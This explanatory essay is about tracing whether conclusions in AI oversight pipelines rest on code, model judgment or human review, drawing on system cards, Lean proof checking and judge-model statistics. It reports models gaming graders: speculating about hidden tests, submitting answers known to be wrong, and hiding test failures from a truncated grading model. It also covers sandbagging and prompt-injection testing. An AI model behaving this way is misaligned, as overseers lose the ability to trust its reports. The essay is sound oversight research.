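# Tracking which conclusions of automated AI oversight rest on a model's judgment

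## How an automated oversight pipeline reaches a conclusion

AI oversight means finding out how an AI system behaves and whether that behaviour is acceptable. Much of it consists of examining records of a model's conversations, the commands it ran, and the reasoning it wrote before answering. A modern language model produces far more records than people can read, so developers leave most of the reading to software, including other AI models. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves.

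An oversight pipeline is a sequence of automated and human steps that turns records of an AI system's behaviour into conclusions about it. Each step produces claims. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, as narrow as "the model deleted a file here" or as broad as "this model is safe to release".

A pipeline can establish a claim using code, an AI model or a person. A deterministic check is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input, such as a unit test (a short program that tests whether a piece of code works), a database lookup or a proof checker. A model judgment is a verdict that an AI model produces by reading the material, and it may vary between runs and model versions. A judge model is an AI model that scores or classifies another model's output. A human review is a person's verdict, whether or not that person first saw a model's verdict.

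Most conclusions mix these methods, and the mixture is hard to see in the final report. A percentage looks the same whether it comes from a program's count, a model's estimate or a researcher's impression.

### The training review of Claude Opus 4.8

A short passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is a good worked example. Anthropic is an AI developer, and Claude is its family of language models. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. Anthropic published this one on 28 May 2026.

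The passage is about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Each attempt is called an episode, and its transcript is the text record of it, including the reasoning the model wrote for itself. Anthropic reviews these transcripts for reward hacking (exploiting loopholes against the spirit of a task) and for anything else unexpected.

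For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Tools running on Claude Opus 4.7, the preceding model, condensed them by recursive summarisation, which means summarising a long text in pieces and then summarising the summaries. The tools also scored each summary on how strongly it reflected surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

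Most notably, Opus 4.8 mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more than its predecessors had. Anthropic reports that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about ways to please a grader that departed from the task's stated purpose. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or worked out the scoring formula from a stated baseline score and then optimised against it. It also presented answers that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, or that it had never derived, and speculated that a task "might be a trap". Anthropic worries that a model that reasons this way may care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding.

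### Tracing the 0.1% backwards

To arrive at that figure, someone or something had to decide whether the behaviour was present in each episode, then count the episodes where it was. Anthropic does not state who or what did this. The scores alone could not have produced the figure, because they measured surprising or concerning behaviour in general, so a further step must have separated grader speculation from everything else that scored high. That step could have been a program searching the summaries for words like "grader", a second pass by a model with a narrower question, or a researcher's estimate after reading many summaries, all of which are consistent with the word "roughly".

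People are very unlikely, though, to have established the rate by reading transcripts at random. At a rate of one in a thousand, several hundred thousand episodes would include a few hundred cases. A researcher who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would expect to find one case and would have a better than one-in-three chance of finding none. For the whole alignment assessment, which includes the training review, Anthropic reports that experts inspected "hundreds or thousands of transcripts" and spent over a hundred hours. A hundred hours spread across 300,000 transcripts is a little over a second each. A model almost certainly found the cases, regardless of who did the final count.

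The step before that is the researchers' reading, which is human review but relied partly on text that a model had written. Anthropic doesn't report how many summaries the researchers read, how they chose which transcripts to open, or whether they opened any with low scores. The last omission matters because reading high-scoring transcripts can expose false alarms, but only low-scoring ones can show what the model missed.

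The scores were a model's judgments, based on summaries rather than the original evidence. If a summary left out the one line in which Opus 4.8 guessed at a hidden test, the score could not reflect it. An incident elsewhere in the same card shows how much a judge model's verdict depends on what it is shown. During internal use, a grading model that saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because tests were failing. Opus 4.8 stopped writing the word "failed" and began producing clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

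The summaries that preceded the scores are also model judgment, because each consists of claims by Opus 4.7 about what a transcript contains. The transcripts were sampled before they were summarized. Code normally draws a sample, but Anthropic does not give the sampling rule and says only that the transcripts came "from across much of the training process". The pipeline starts with the transcripts themselves, which are records rather than claims.

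Unlike the 0.1% figure, the "increase" is a human impression. Anthropic compares Opus 4.8 with what its staff had "anecdotally found in prior models", and there is no earlier percentage for comparison.

Another figure in the same card is of similar size, but its basis is much clearer because readers can tell what produced the verdicts. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.8, while browsing the web, would obey hostile instructions planted in web pages, an attack known as prompt injection. With safeguards on and the model reasoning before it acted, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. A "programmatic checker" inside each of the 129 test environments decided whether an attack had worked. The attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to the newer model.

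### What Anthropic built on the review

In its summary of findings, Anthropic calls grader speculation the most concerning trend in the training of Opus 4.8, but says it did not lead to more unwanted outward behaviour. The second claim rests partly on an automated behavioural audit scored by a judge model. The card's risk section summarises the whole assessment as "broadly unconcerning alignment properties". Anthropic concludes from this and the model's capabilities that Opus 4.8 does not raise the risk from misaligned AI above the level it had already assessed. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

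The last step is a human review, but models produced much of the material it relies on, which a reader who looks only at that step would miss. The review itself is also loose. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on system cards, describes how Anthropic settles such risk categories: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good.

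Later documents also rely on conclusions from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case on misalignment as numbered claims. Claim 3.4 is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited the August report for its overall judgment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The numbering makes the argument easier to follow, but it does not show which parts of the assessment a model decided.

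Anthropic also put a model at the top of the pipeline. It gave a near-final draft of the alignment section to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.8, along with access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was a fair summary. The review found no false statements. It noted that no evaluation tested specifically for gaming of the training process, which weakens the claim that grader speculation had no outward effect. It also recommended confirming that one claim about late-training transcripts was based on a check of the released version. This recommendation concerns provenance, the record of what a claim was derived from, by which steps and by whom. Anthropic's short reply addressed only the missing evaluation.

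### Later cards give more detail

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes a larger review and is more open about which work models did and which people did. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined noteworthy claims directly. The card also states the basis for some findings. For example, it reports that when Opus 5 made unrequested changes to a project, it disclosed them at least partially in every episode "whose transcript was read in full". A reader can infer that this finding rests on some of the 400 transcripts that models read, not on the 1.5 million episodes that the tools summarised.

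Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released on 1 September, gives the fuller account of grader speculation. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the full transcript and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model reasoned about a grader. Episodes whose prompt already mentioned a grader do not count as positive. Anthropic also found that leaving those episodes out of the calculation altogether did not change the pattern.

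| | Anthropic on Opus 4.8, May | Anthropic on Opus 5, July | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes examined | Several hundred thousand, from much of training | About 1.5 million, from the final phase | Number not stated; monitoring ran through reinforcement learning |
| Basis of the models' verdicts | Summaries | Summaries, plus about 400 full transcripts | Full transcripts |
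| What people read | Summaries and related transcripts | Summaries, underlying transcripts, noteworthy claims | Not stated for this measure |
| Rate for reasoning about graders | Roughly 0.1%; source of the count not stated | None given | About 5% in alignment-related environments, from the judge's verdicts |

The 0.1% and 5% figures measure different things, so comparing them does not establish a fiftyfold rise. The September definition includes any reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned, and Anthropic does not think most of the flagged cases involve gaming the grader.

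The September measure of successful cheating is more similar to the May figure. It covers episodes in which the model looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials and earned reward by doing so. On a large family of coding tasks, the rate was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1, against 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Anthropic had the judge model decide whether an episode earned reward, perhaps because the question was whether the cheating in particular had earned it. Without being told this, many readers would wrongly guess that a program had looked up the reward, since a program could plausibly do that.

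In the same card, Anthropic effectively labels the method behind one of its findings. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic writes that it observed this "(through manual review)", so the reader knows that people noticed the problem. This matters because, as Anthropic adds, model-based classifiers often cannot tell what should count as a reward hack in such environments.

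Naming the method does not always make a figure clear. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that, by a judge model's scores, the model's awareness of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The card explains the scoring scale, but an outside reader, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, still found it unclear how common such awareness was and found little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour.

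### The proposal

The proposal is to do for every claim in a pipeline what Anthropic did in those three words. Each claim would carry a method label, which records whether a deterministic check, a model judgment or a human review established it. A propagation rule would then compute each conclusion's label from the labels of the claims it rests on.

A labelled conclusion should let readers determine what it rests on and whether it would still hold if the model judgments were removed.

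The 0.1% figure rests on a sample of logged transcripts, Opus 4.7's summaries and scores, human reading of an unstated selection, and a count of unknown origin. Labelling would have forced somebody to write down the missing facts at the time or leave a visible blank, though it could not have supplied them after publication.

The second question has different answers for different parts of the finding. Without Opus 4.7's contribution, the claim that Opus 4.8 sometimes speculates about graders would still stand, provided that researchers read the transcripts in which it did so, because a person can confirm an example by reading it, however it was found. The rate would not stand, because it depends on hundreds of thousands of episodes that no person read. Neither would the reassuring half of the review, in which Anthropic reports that it saw no clear instances of deceptive or highly surprising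 actions unrelated to solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. A claim that something is absent from a large body of text is only as reliable as the reading of the whole body, and a model did most of that reading.

The proposal faces serious objections. A label identifies a method, not how reliable it is, so an excellent judge model and a poor one would get the same label unless each claim also carried a certainty grade, a rating of how strongly the evidence supports it. Almost every conclusion may end up labeled "model judgment", because one model-written summary early in a pipeline affects every conclusion that follows, and readers learn very little from a label that appears on every line. Labels may also give false reassurance. For example, readers may take "human review" to mean that a person read the transcripts when that person read a model's account of them.

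## What a deterministic check establishes

Anyone who has the program and the input for a deterministic check can rerun it and confirm the result. A verdict from a judge model or a person can't be confirmed this way. But the check shows only that the input meets the condition the program tests for. Somebody still has to judge whether that condition is the right one.

Suppose a model writes a function that is supposed to sort lists. A unit test gives the function the list 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3 back. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass, because whoever wrote the test decided that one list was enough. The verdict is accurate and reproducible, but the function does not sort lists.

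The choice of inputs matters in the same way. The 0.5% success rate in Anthropic's prompt-injection test, for example, depends on which attacks the testers tried and what the program counted as success. A model can make any of these choices. When a model writes the unit tests, each test is still a deterministic check, but the claim "this code works" rests on the model's judgment about what to test.

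### How Lean tracks what a proof assumes

Mathematicians already use a system, Lean, that automatically carries labels from a result to the results that depend on it. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to check them. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, which are statements assumed without proof.

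A large proof may use thousands of earlier theorems, some of which may be unfinished. Lean lets an author skip a proof by writing the placeholder `sorry`, which invokes `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything. In the editor, a blue double check mark appears beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the mark appears even when the theorem depends on another theorem whose proof is just `sorry`.

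The command `#print axioms` exposes the problem. It lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, whether directly or through other theorems.

| What the command lists | What it means |
|---|---|
| Only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` | The proof is complete and uses only Lean's three standard mathematical axioms |
| `sorryAx` | This theorem, or one it depends on, is unfinished |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` | The proof relies on Lean's whole compiler, not just the much smaller kernel |
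| Anything else | An author added an assumption, and the theorem is only as good as that assumption |

Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the same manual, illustrates the command with a theorem named `lazy`, which states that 4 equals 2 + 1 + 1 and has a placeholder instead of a proof. Although the statement is true, `sorryAx` appears in the list, because the list shows how an author established the theorem, not whether it is true.

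Lean works out the list of axioms from the proof itself, however many theorems lie in between, so nobody has to remember to pass the warning on. A project can also make its build fail if the list changes, so that an update to someone else's library cannot add an assumption unnoticed. Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, has a setting that lists the permitted axioms. In Lean's example, the default is the standard three.

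These labels apply to individual proofs, not to theorems. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so its logic cannot express "this theorem was proved without axiom X", as *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains. The command therefore has to inspect the particular proof from outside the logic. An oversight pipeline likewise has to attach the label to the derivation, because the sentence "The model deleted a file" is the same whether it came from a search of the command log or from a judge model's reading.

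Every step of a Lean proof is in a form the kernel can read. Most pipelines lack this advantage. When a model summarises a transcript, for example, the summary doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Lean's developers fixed a serious one in July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), malicious code could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one, even under Comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. A label for a deterministic check should therefore include the program's version, so that people know which checks to rerun after a fix. This matters more when models write the proofs. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated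 proofs with malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for both.

### A checked proof of the wrong statement

A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, asked better-informed people and concluded that an invalid result is more likely to come from an incorrectly coded problem statement than from a kernel bug.

In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described a case from January. A project on the prime number theorem needed a Lean proof of an inequality. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated the informal inequality into Lean. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, then proved it very quickly, and Lean accepted the proof.

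The inequality contained the term n^(3/2). In the Lean version, 3/2 was a division of natural numbers, which drops the remainder and gives 1, so the term became n^1. AlphaProof had proved a different inequality from the one the project needed.

Listing the axioms would not have revealed this, because the proof was a valid proof of the formal statement. The error was in the translation, which a model had produced. Tao says he probably reviewed it with too little care because it compiled and "looked" right. The deterministic check established only the formal claim, so the English claim also rested on a model's judgment and a quick human review.

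Tao approved a corrected statement, which removed the old proof, and opened a new task for the intended result. He points out that a human formalizer might have noticed the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove. He also expects that the error would have surfaced when someone tried to use the result elsewhere in the project. An error in the final theorem would not surface this way, because nothing else in the project uses that theorem.

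The kernel catches some bad translations. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) attains its maximum. If the translator forgets to require that the set is non-empty, the Lean statement is false and has no valid proof. But if the translator swaps the order of "there is a point x" and "for every point y", the statement says only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because x can be the same point as y. Lean will accept a one-line proof, and people may later cite it as the real theorem. In general, a mistranslation that makes a claim too strong tends to block the proof, while one that makes it too weak makes the proof easier.

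A formal theorem can be correct and still leave claims in English unsettled. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-written proof about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version that took GPT-6 Astra 17 hours to write and verify. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speeds in finite time, which establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem. But Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes the proof as eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". A proof checker cannot determine whether the official wording captures the question that mathematicians cared about.

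Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof also does not correspond to the written one. This does not refute the theorem, but it means the Lean check does not verify the written argument. Hansen also argues that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no program can solve for every case. If so, no deterministic check can cover translation in general, although a person can still compare a particular statement with its Lean version.

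Many results now need that comparison. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, says that AI-generated code needs testing before readers rely on it, and that nobody has yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. Tao had warned in February that extra axioms or a subtle error in the formal statement can make a "Lean certificate" worthless. Software can find the axioms, and a tool called Comparator reduces the work of checking the statement. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate trusted file, and Comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The person still has to get a short statement and its definitions right, but doesn't have to check the proof.

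### Tracing numbers in papers by AI agents

Most oversight claims are far less precise than a theorem. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) tested a deterministic check on messier material, the numbers in research papers written by AI agents. The papers came from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems. A judge model passed 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity, and commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication.

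To see what was wrong, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, of which 211 were reported results and most of the rest were settings. They found no proper support for 53 of the results. But 47 of those 53 did appear in the agent's own files, where they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another gave a single run's result as the average of three. After correcting for how they had sampled the numbers, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

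This rules out the obvious automated test, which is to search the agent's files for the number. That test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. The researchers' checker has to establish that the number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no AI model, and works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It scores each match by the words that the two contexts share. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set describing the entry, the score is |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|). Long, generic descriptions score lower. The best match must reach 0.12.
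3. It repeats the scoring for ten decoys, which are numbers that differ from the real one by a few units in the last decimal place. The real number must outscore all of them.

In one paper, the entropy value 0.8749 matched an entry named `half_chain_entropy_bits`, and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified it. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. That number matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify the result.

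The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators agreed that 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92%. Its recall (the share of traceable numbers it certified) was only about a third on held-out submissions, after correcting for sampling. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to label each number. They compared the methods on the 129 results they had not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable. The checker's recall looks higher in this comparison because the sample contained extra certified claims.

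| Method | Accepted | Traceable among those accepted | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Deterministic checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

Claude found nearly everything that was traceable but was worse at spotting misattribution. It accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the full sample, while the checker accepted 7. Claude's agreement with the human labels across the four categories was 0.55 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two annotators' agreement with each other was 0.89. On the simpler question of whether a number was traceable, Claude's agreement was 0.64 and the annotators' was 0.96.

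The human labels are less reliable than those figures suggest. The two annotators' agreement was 0.75 before a consistency review that used an AI assistant, after which one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules. The other annotator had independently chosen the revised label in all four cases. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims, a very small sample, without seeing the original labels, agreement with those labels was 0.56, about the same as Claude's.

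Unlike Lean's kernel, the checker is often wrong about the claim readers care about, which is that a number came from the stated experiment. It guarantees only that two sets of words overlap enough and that no decoy does better. The claim about the experiment is an inference from this result, and it is false for about one certified number in twelve. Verdicts from both Lean's kernel and the checker would carry the label "deterministic check".

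People also set the checker's threshold and decided which files counted as evidence. During development, they noticed that the checker was treating the agent's own rendered paper as evidence, so a number could be matched with itself. They excluded those files, and the test results did not change.

### Code first, then a model, then people

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having the checker certify the claims it can, then having a model sort through the rest before people make the final decision on them. This order starts with the method that is most reproducible and uses the fewest resources, and it saves human attention for claims that the code could not settle.

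The check works only if nobody treats a missing certificate as a failure. On the held-out submissions, 19 of the 31 numbers that the checker did not certify were traceable. Often the right entry was there, but the sentence contained so many numbers that the word overlap fell just short. Among the uncertified numbers in the comparison above, Claude's "traceable" verdicts were right 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to help a reviewer decide where to look first but not to replace the review.

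The figures also support a small change to this order, which is to run the model over the certified claims as well. In the comparison, Claude rejected five of the six numbers that the checker had wrongly certified and none of the 51 correct ones, though five cases are limited evidence.

The same reasoning applies to much of the work that developers now give to judge models, such as checking whether a quotation appears in a document, whether a citation's identifier exists, or whether a file has changed since a certain date. These questions have exact answers, and using a model to answer them adds a chance of error and makes errors harder to trace. When a coded rule fails, an engineer can usually find the line responsible and fix it.

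Code can answer part of many broader questions. In Anthropic's September measure of successful cheating, for example, a program could look up whether an episode earned reward, and the judge model would only have to decide whether cheating was the reason. Each part of the question then gets its own label.

| Question about an AI agent | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Does the passage quoted in a summary appear in the transcript? | Text search |
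| Did the agent run a command that deletes files? | Lookup in the command log |
| Did the deletion go beyond what the user had asked for? | Model judgment, with human review of unclear cases |
| Did the agent intend to mislead the user about it? | No deterministic check exists; model judgment and human review of the available evidence |

### Questions that no program can settle

The last question in the table is the kind that matters most in oversight. People want to know whether a model is deceiving them or would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching. They can't find out by looking up a field in a log, because no field records intent.

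Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran into this limit even with numbers. Their annotators could not find six of the reported results in the agents' files. Some seemed to be quoted from earlier papers, and others looked like values an agent had worked out while writing and never saved. The researchers argue that fabrication is a matter of intent, and the files alone could not show that any of the six results was fabricated.

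A developer can instead check something related to intent, such as how often the word "grader" appears in a model's reasoning. But a model can reason about a grader without using the word, and Opus 4.8 has already avoided the word "failed" to get past a grading model. As training rewards a model more for passing a fixed rule, passing becomes weaker evidence of anything else.

If readers trust deterministic checks most, labelling conclusions by how they were reached could give developers more reason to replace a hard question with one that a program can answer. For example, "The word 'grader' appears in 0.1% of episodes" would get a stronger label than "The model speculated about how to please its grader in 0.1% of episodes", although the second claim is much closer to what an overseer needs to know.

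## What a model's judgment establishes

When no program can settle a question, such as whether a model was guessing how to please its grader, a judge model usually assesses it.

The judge receives a prompt containing instructions, the material to assess, and the required answer format, such as yes or no, or a score out of ten. It generates a reply like any other language model. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), software picks one, and the process repeats. Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. A program then extracts and stores the verdict.

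Software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a judge's verdict can change between runs. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 70% for a transcript, about seven runs in ten will flag it. A developer can measure this variation by running the judge repeatedly on the same material, without any human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, counts repeated runs as one source of uncertainty in the estimates. A majority vote across runs is more stable, but for this transcript it would settle on "yes" whether or not that is correct.

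People also choose the cut-off that turns a score into a finding. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview score 780 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.8, using a scale of 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). A researcher reviewed all five cases that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern. None showed clear sandbagging, but this review could not catch anything the judge had missed.

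### From near-perfect to near-useless

The accuracy of a judge that answers yes or no has two measures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Youden's J is their sum minus 1. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags real cases and non-cases at the same rate.

Fiedler measured J for judges deciding whether models had answered exam questions correctly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared judges' verdicts with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see replies from two models and pick the better one.

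| Judge | What it judged | J | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Maths answers by Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | Fiedler |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 | Fiedler |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology answers by Gemma 3 12B | 0.18 | Fiedler |
| Mistral Large | Biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.38 | Fiedler |
| Mistral Large | Biology answers by Gemma 3 12B | 0.09 | Fiedler |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | Chen and colleagues |
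| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | Chen and colleagues |

Every row would carry the label "model judgment". The 0.09 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so Mistral Large's verdicts on those biology answers may have been worthless. The same judge did much better on another model's biology answers.

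The Chatbot Arena figures are rough because Chen and colleagues estimated each one from fewer than 50 conversations, too few to establish that GPT-4o-mini beats the newer GPT-5.2 on any pairing. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time on a full dataset of such comparisons. Some of the 32% disagreement is probably a difference of taste, since there is no answer key for which of two replies is better.

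### What the 90.3% in Peerify measures

Reviewers of scientific papers often make factual claims about them, such as that a particular experiment is missing. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) collected 800 of these claims from reviews for two machine-learning conferences and labelled each one supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. Two people also labelled 300 of the claims by hand, agreeing almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of about 0.96) and settling their differences by discussion.

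The automated labels matched this human consensus on 271 of the 300 claims, or 90.3%. Of the 29 mismatches, 20 were between "partially supported" and an adjacent label, and only three were between "supported" and "not supported".

However, people helped produce the "automated" labels. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every claim separately, and a person decided the 320 of 800 claims on which they disagreed. In 26 of those, the person rejected both models' labels. These counts imply that GPT-5-mini alone would have matched the final labels on 80% of claims, and Sonnet 4.6 on 77%. Even these figures overstate the models' accuracy, because any label they agreed on became final without a check, so a mistake they shared counts as a match.

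The text the models read also matters. They labelled the 800 claims twice, once from the authors' replies to the reviewer and once from the paper itself. The 90.3% must refer to the labels based on the replies, because the 300 audited labels include 117 that are "partially supported", and only 93 of the 800 labels based on the papers are. A caption in *Peerify* wrongly attributes the audited labels to the reading of the paper.

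The two sets of labels matched on only 175 of the 800 claims (21.9%), and about 20% would have matched if one set had been shuffled at random. Both sets used the same models, claims and four possible answers. Whether the authors conceded a point was almost unrelated to whether their paper supported it, so a label that omits the evidence the judge read could mislead badly.

Models working alone did much worse on the hand-labelled claims. OpenAI's o4-mini, given passages retrieved from the paper, matched the human labels on at most 26% of them. Always answering "partially supported" would have scored 36%. No model that received the whole paper exceeded 38%. These models did not see the authors' replies, which probably explains part of the gap.

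On claims extracted from the papers themselves, o4-mini's accuracy reached 90%. But every one of those claims was supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues examined 150 errors that five models made on this easy set:

- In 83, the model had the right passage but withheld "supported" because the passage did not repeat some fine detail.
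- In 54, the retrieval step had not supplied the right passage.
- In 13, the reply was too malformed to yield a label.

Changing the instructions might fix many of the 83, and better retrieval would fix many of the 54, without any change to the judge model. Accuracy is therefore a property of the model, prompt and input together. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had first split the reviews into claims. It found only 59% of the claims in a reference list, and the 90.3% excludes any it missed.

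### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a developer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can correct the rate it reports. The flags are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

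Rogan and Gladen published this correction for imperfect screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and adds a confidence interval.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 120 of them, or 1.2%. The true rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.79, or about 0.25%, so about 25 transcripts contain the behaviour. The judge flags 20 of these and misses five. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,975, or about 100. About one flag in six is therefore correct, and the raw rate is nearly five times the true rate.

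This judge is good by most standards, with a J of 0.79, but harmless transcripts are so common that even a 1% error rate on them produces more false positives than there are real cases. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 4.8% and too low when it is above.

For rare behaviours, the result depends heavily on the exact specificity. In the next table, the sensitivity stays at 0.80 and the flagged rate at 1.2%.

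| Specificity | Corrected true rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | Below zero, which is impossible | – |
| 0.988 | 0% | None |
| 0.990 | 0.25% | 17% |
| 0.995 | 0.88% | 59% |
| 0.999 | 1.38% | 92% |

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of human labelling. If people labelled 1,000 harmless transcripts and the judge left 990 of them unflagged, the 95% margin of error on specificity would be about 0.6 percentage points, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To cut the margin to 0.2 points, people would have to label about 9,500 harmless transcripts, nearly as many as the judge originally read, and the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.5%.

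Lee and colleagues therefore ask when a developer should ignore the judge and have people label a random sample instead. Under their condition, a judge that is right 99% of the time, both on transcripts that show the behaviour and on those that don't, gives a more precise estimate than human labelling only if the behaviour occurs in more than about 1% of cases. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labelling, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

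Judge models are therefore much better suited to finding rare misbehaviour than to counting it. In the example above, people could read all 120 flagged transcripts in a few days and find 20 real cases. They would need to read about 8,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find as many.

### Labelling a fresh sample instead

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the material that the judge has labelled. The developer subtracts the human rate on that sample from the judge's rate on it, then subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on all the material.

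For example, suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and find three real cases, while the judge flagged 12. The judge's rate was then 0.9 percentage points too high, and subtracting that from the judge's 1.2% gives an estimate of 0.3%. The margin of error is still wide because the sample contains only three real cases.

A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get. If the verdicts carry no information, their weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone, so a poor judge does little to improve or worsen it.

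Chen and colleagues compared the methods by using the Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each rival. They treated 10% of the votes as known and used the judges' verdicts for the rest, then repeated this with 1,000 random splits and computed 90% confidence intervals. In several cases, the intervals from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. The intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction always contained it, but only because they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about 90% of the time, as intended.

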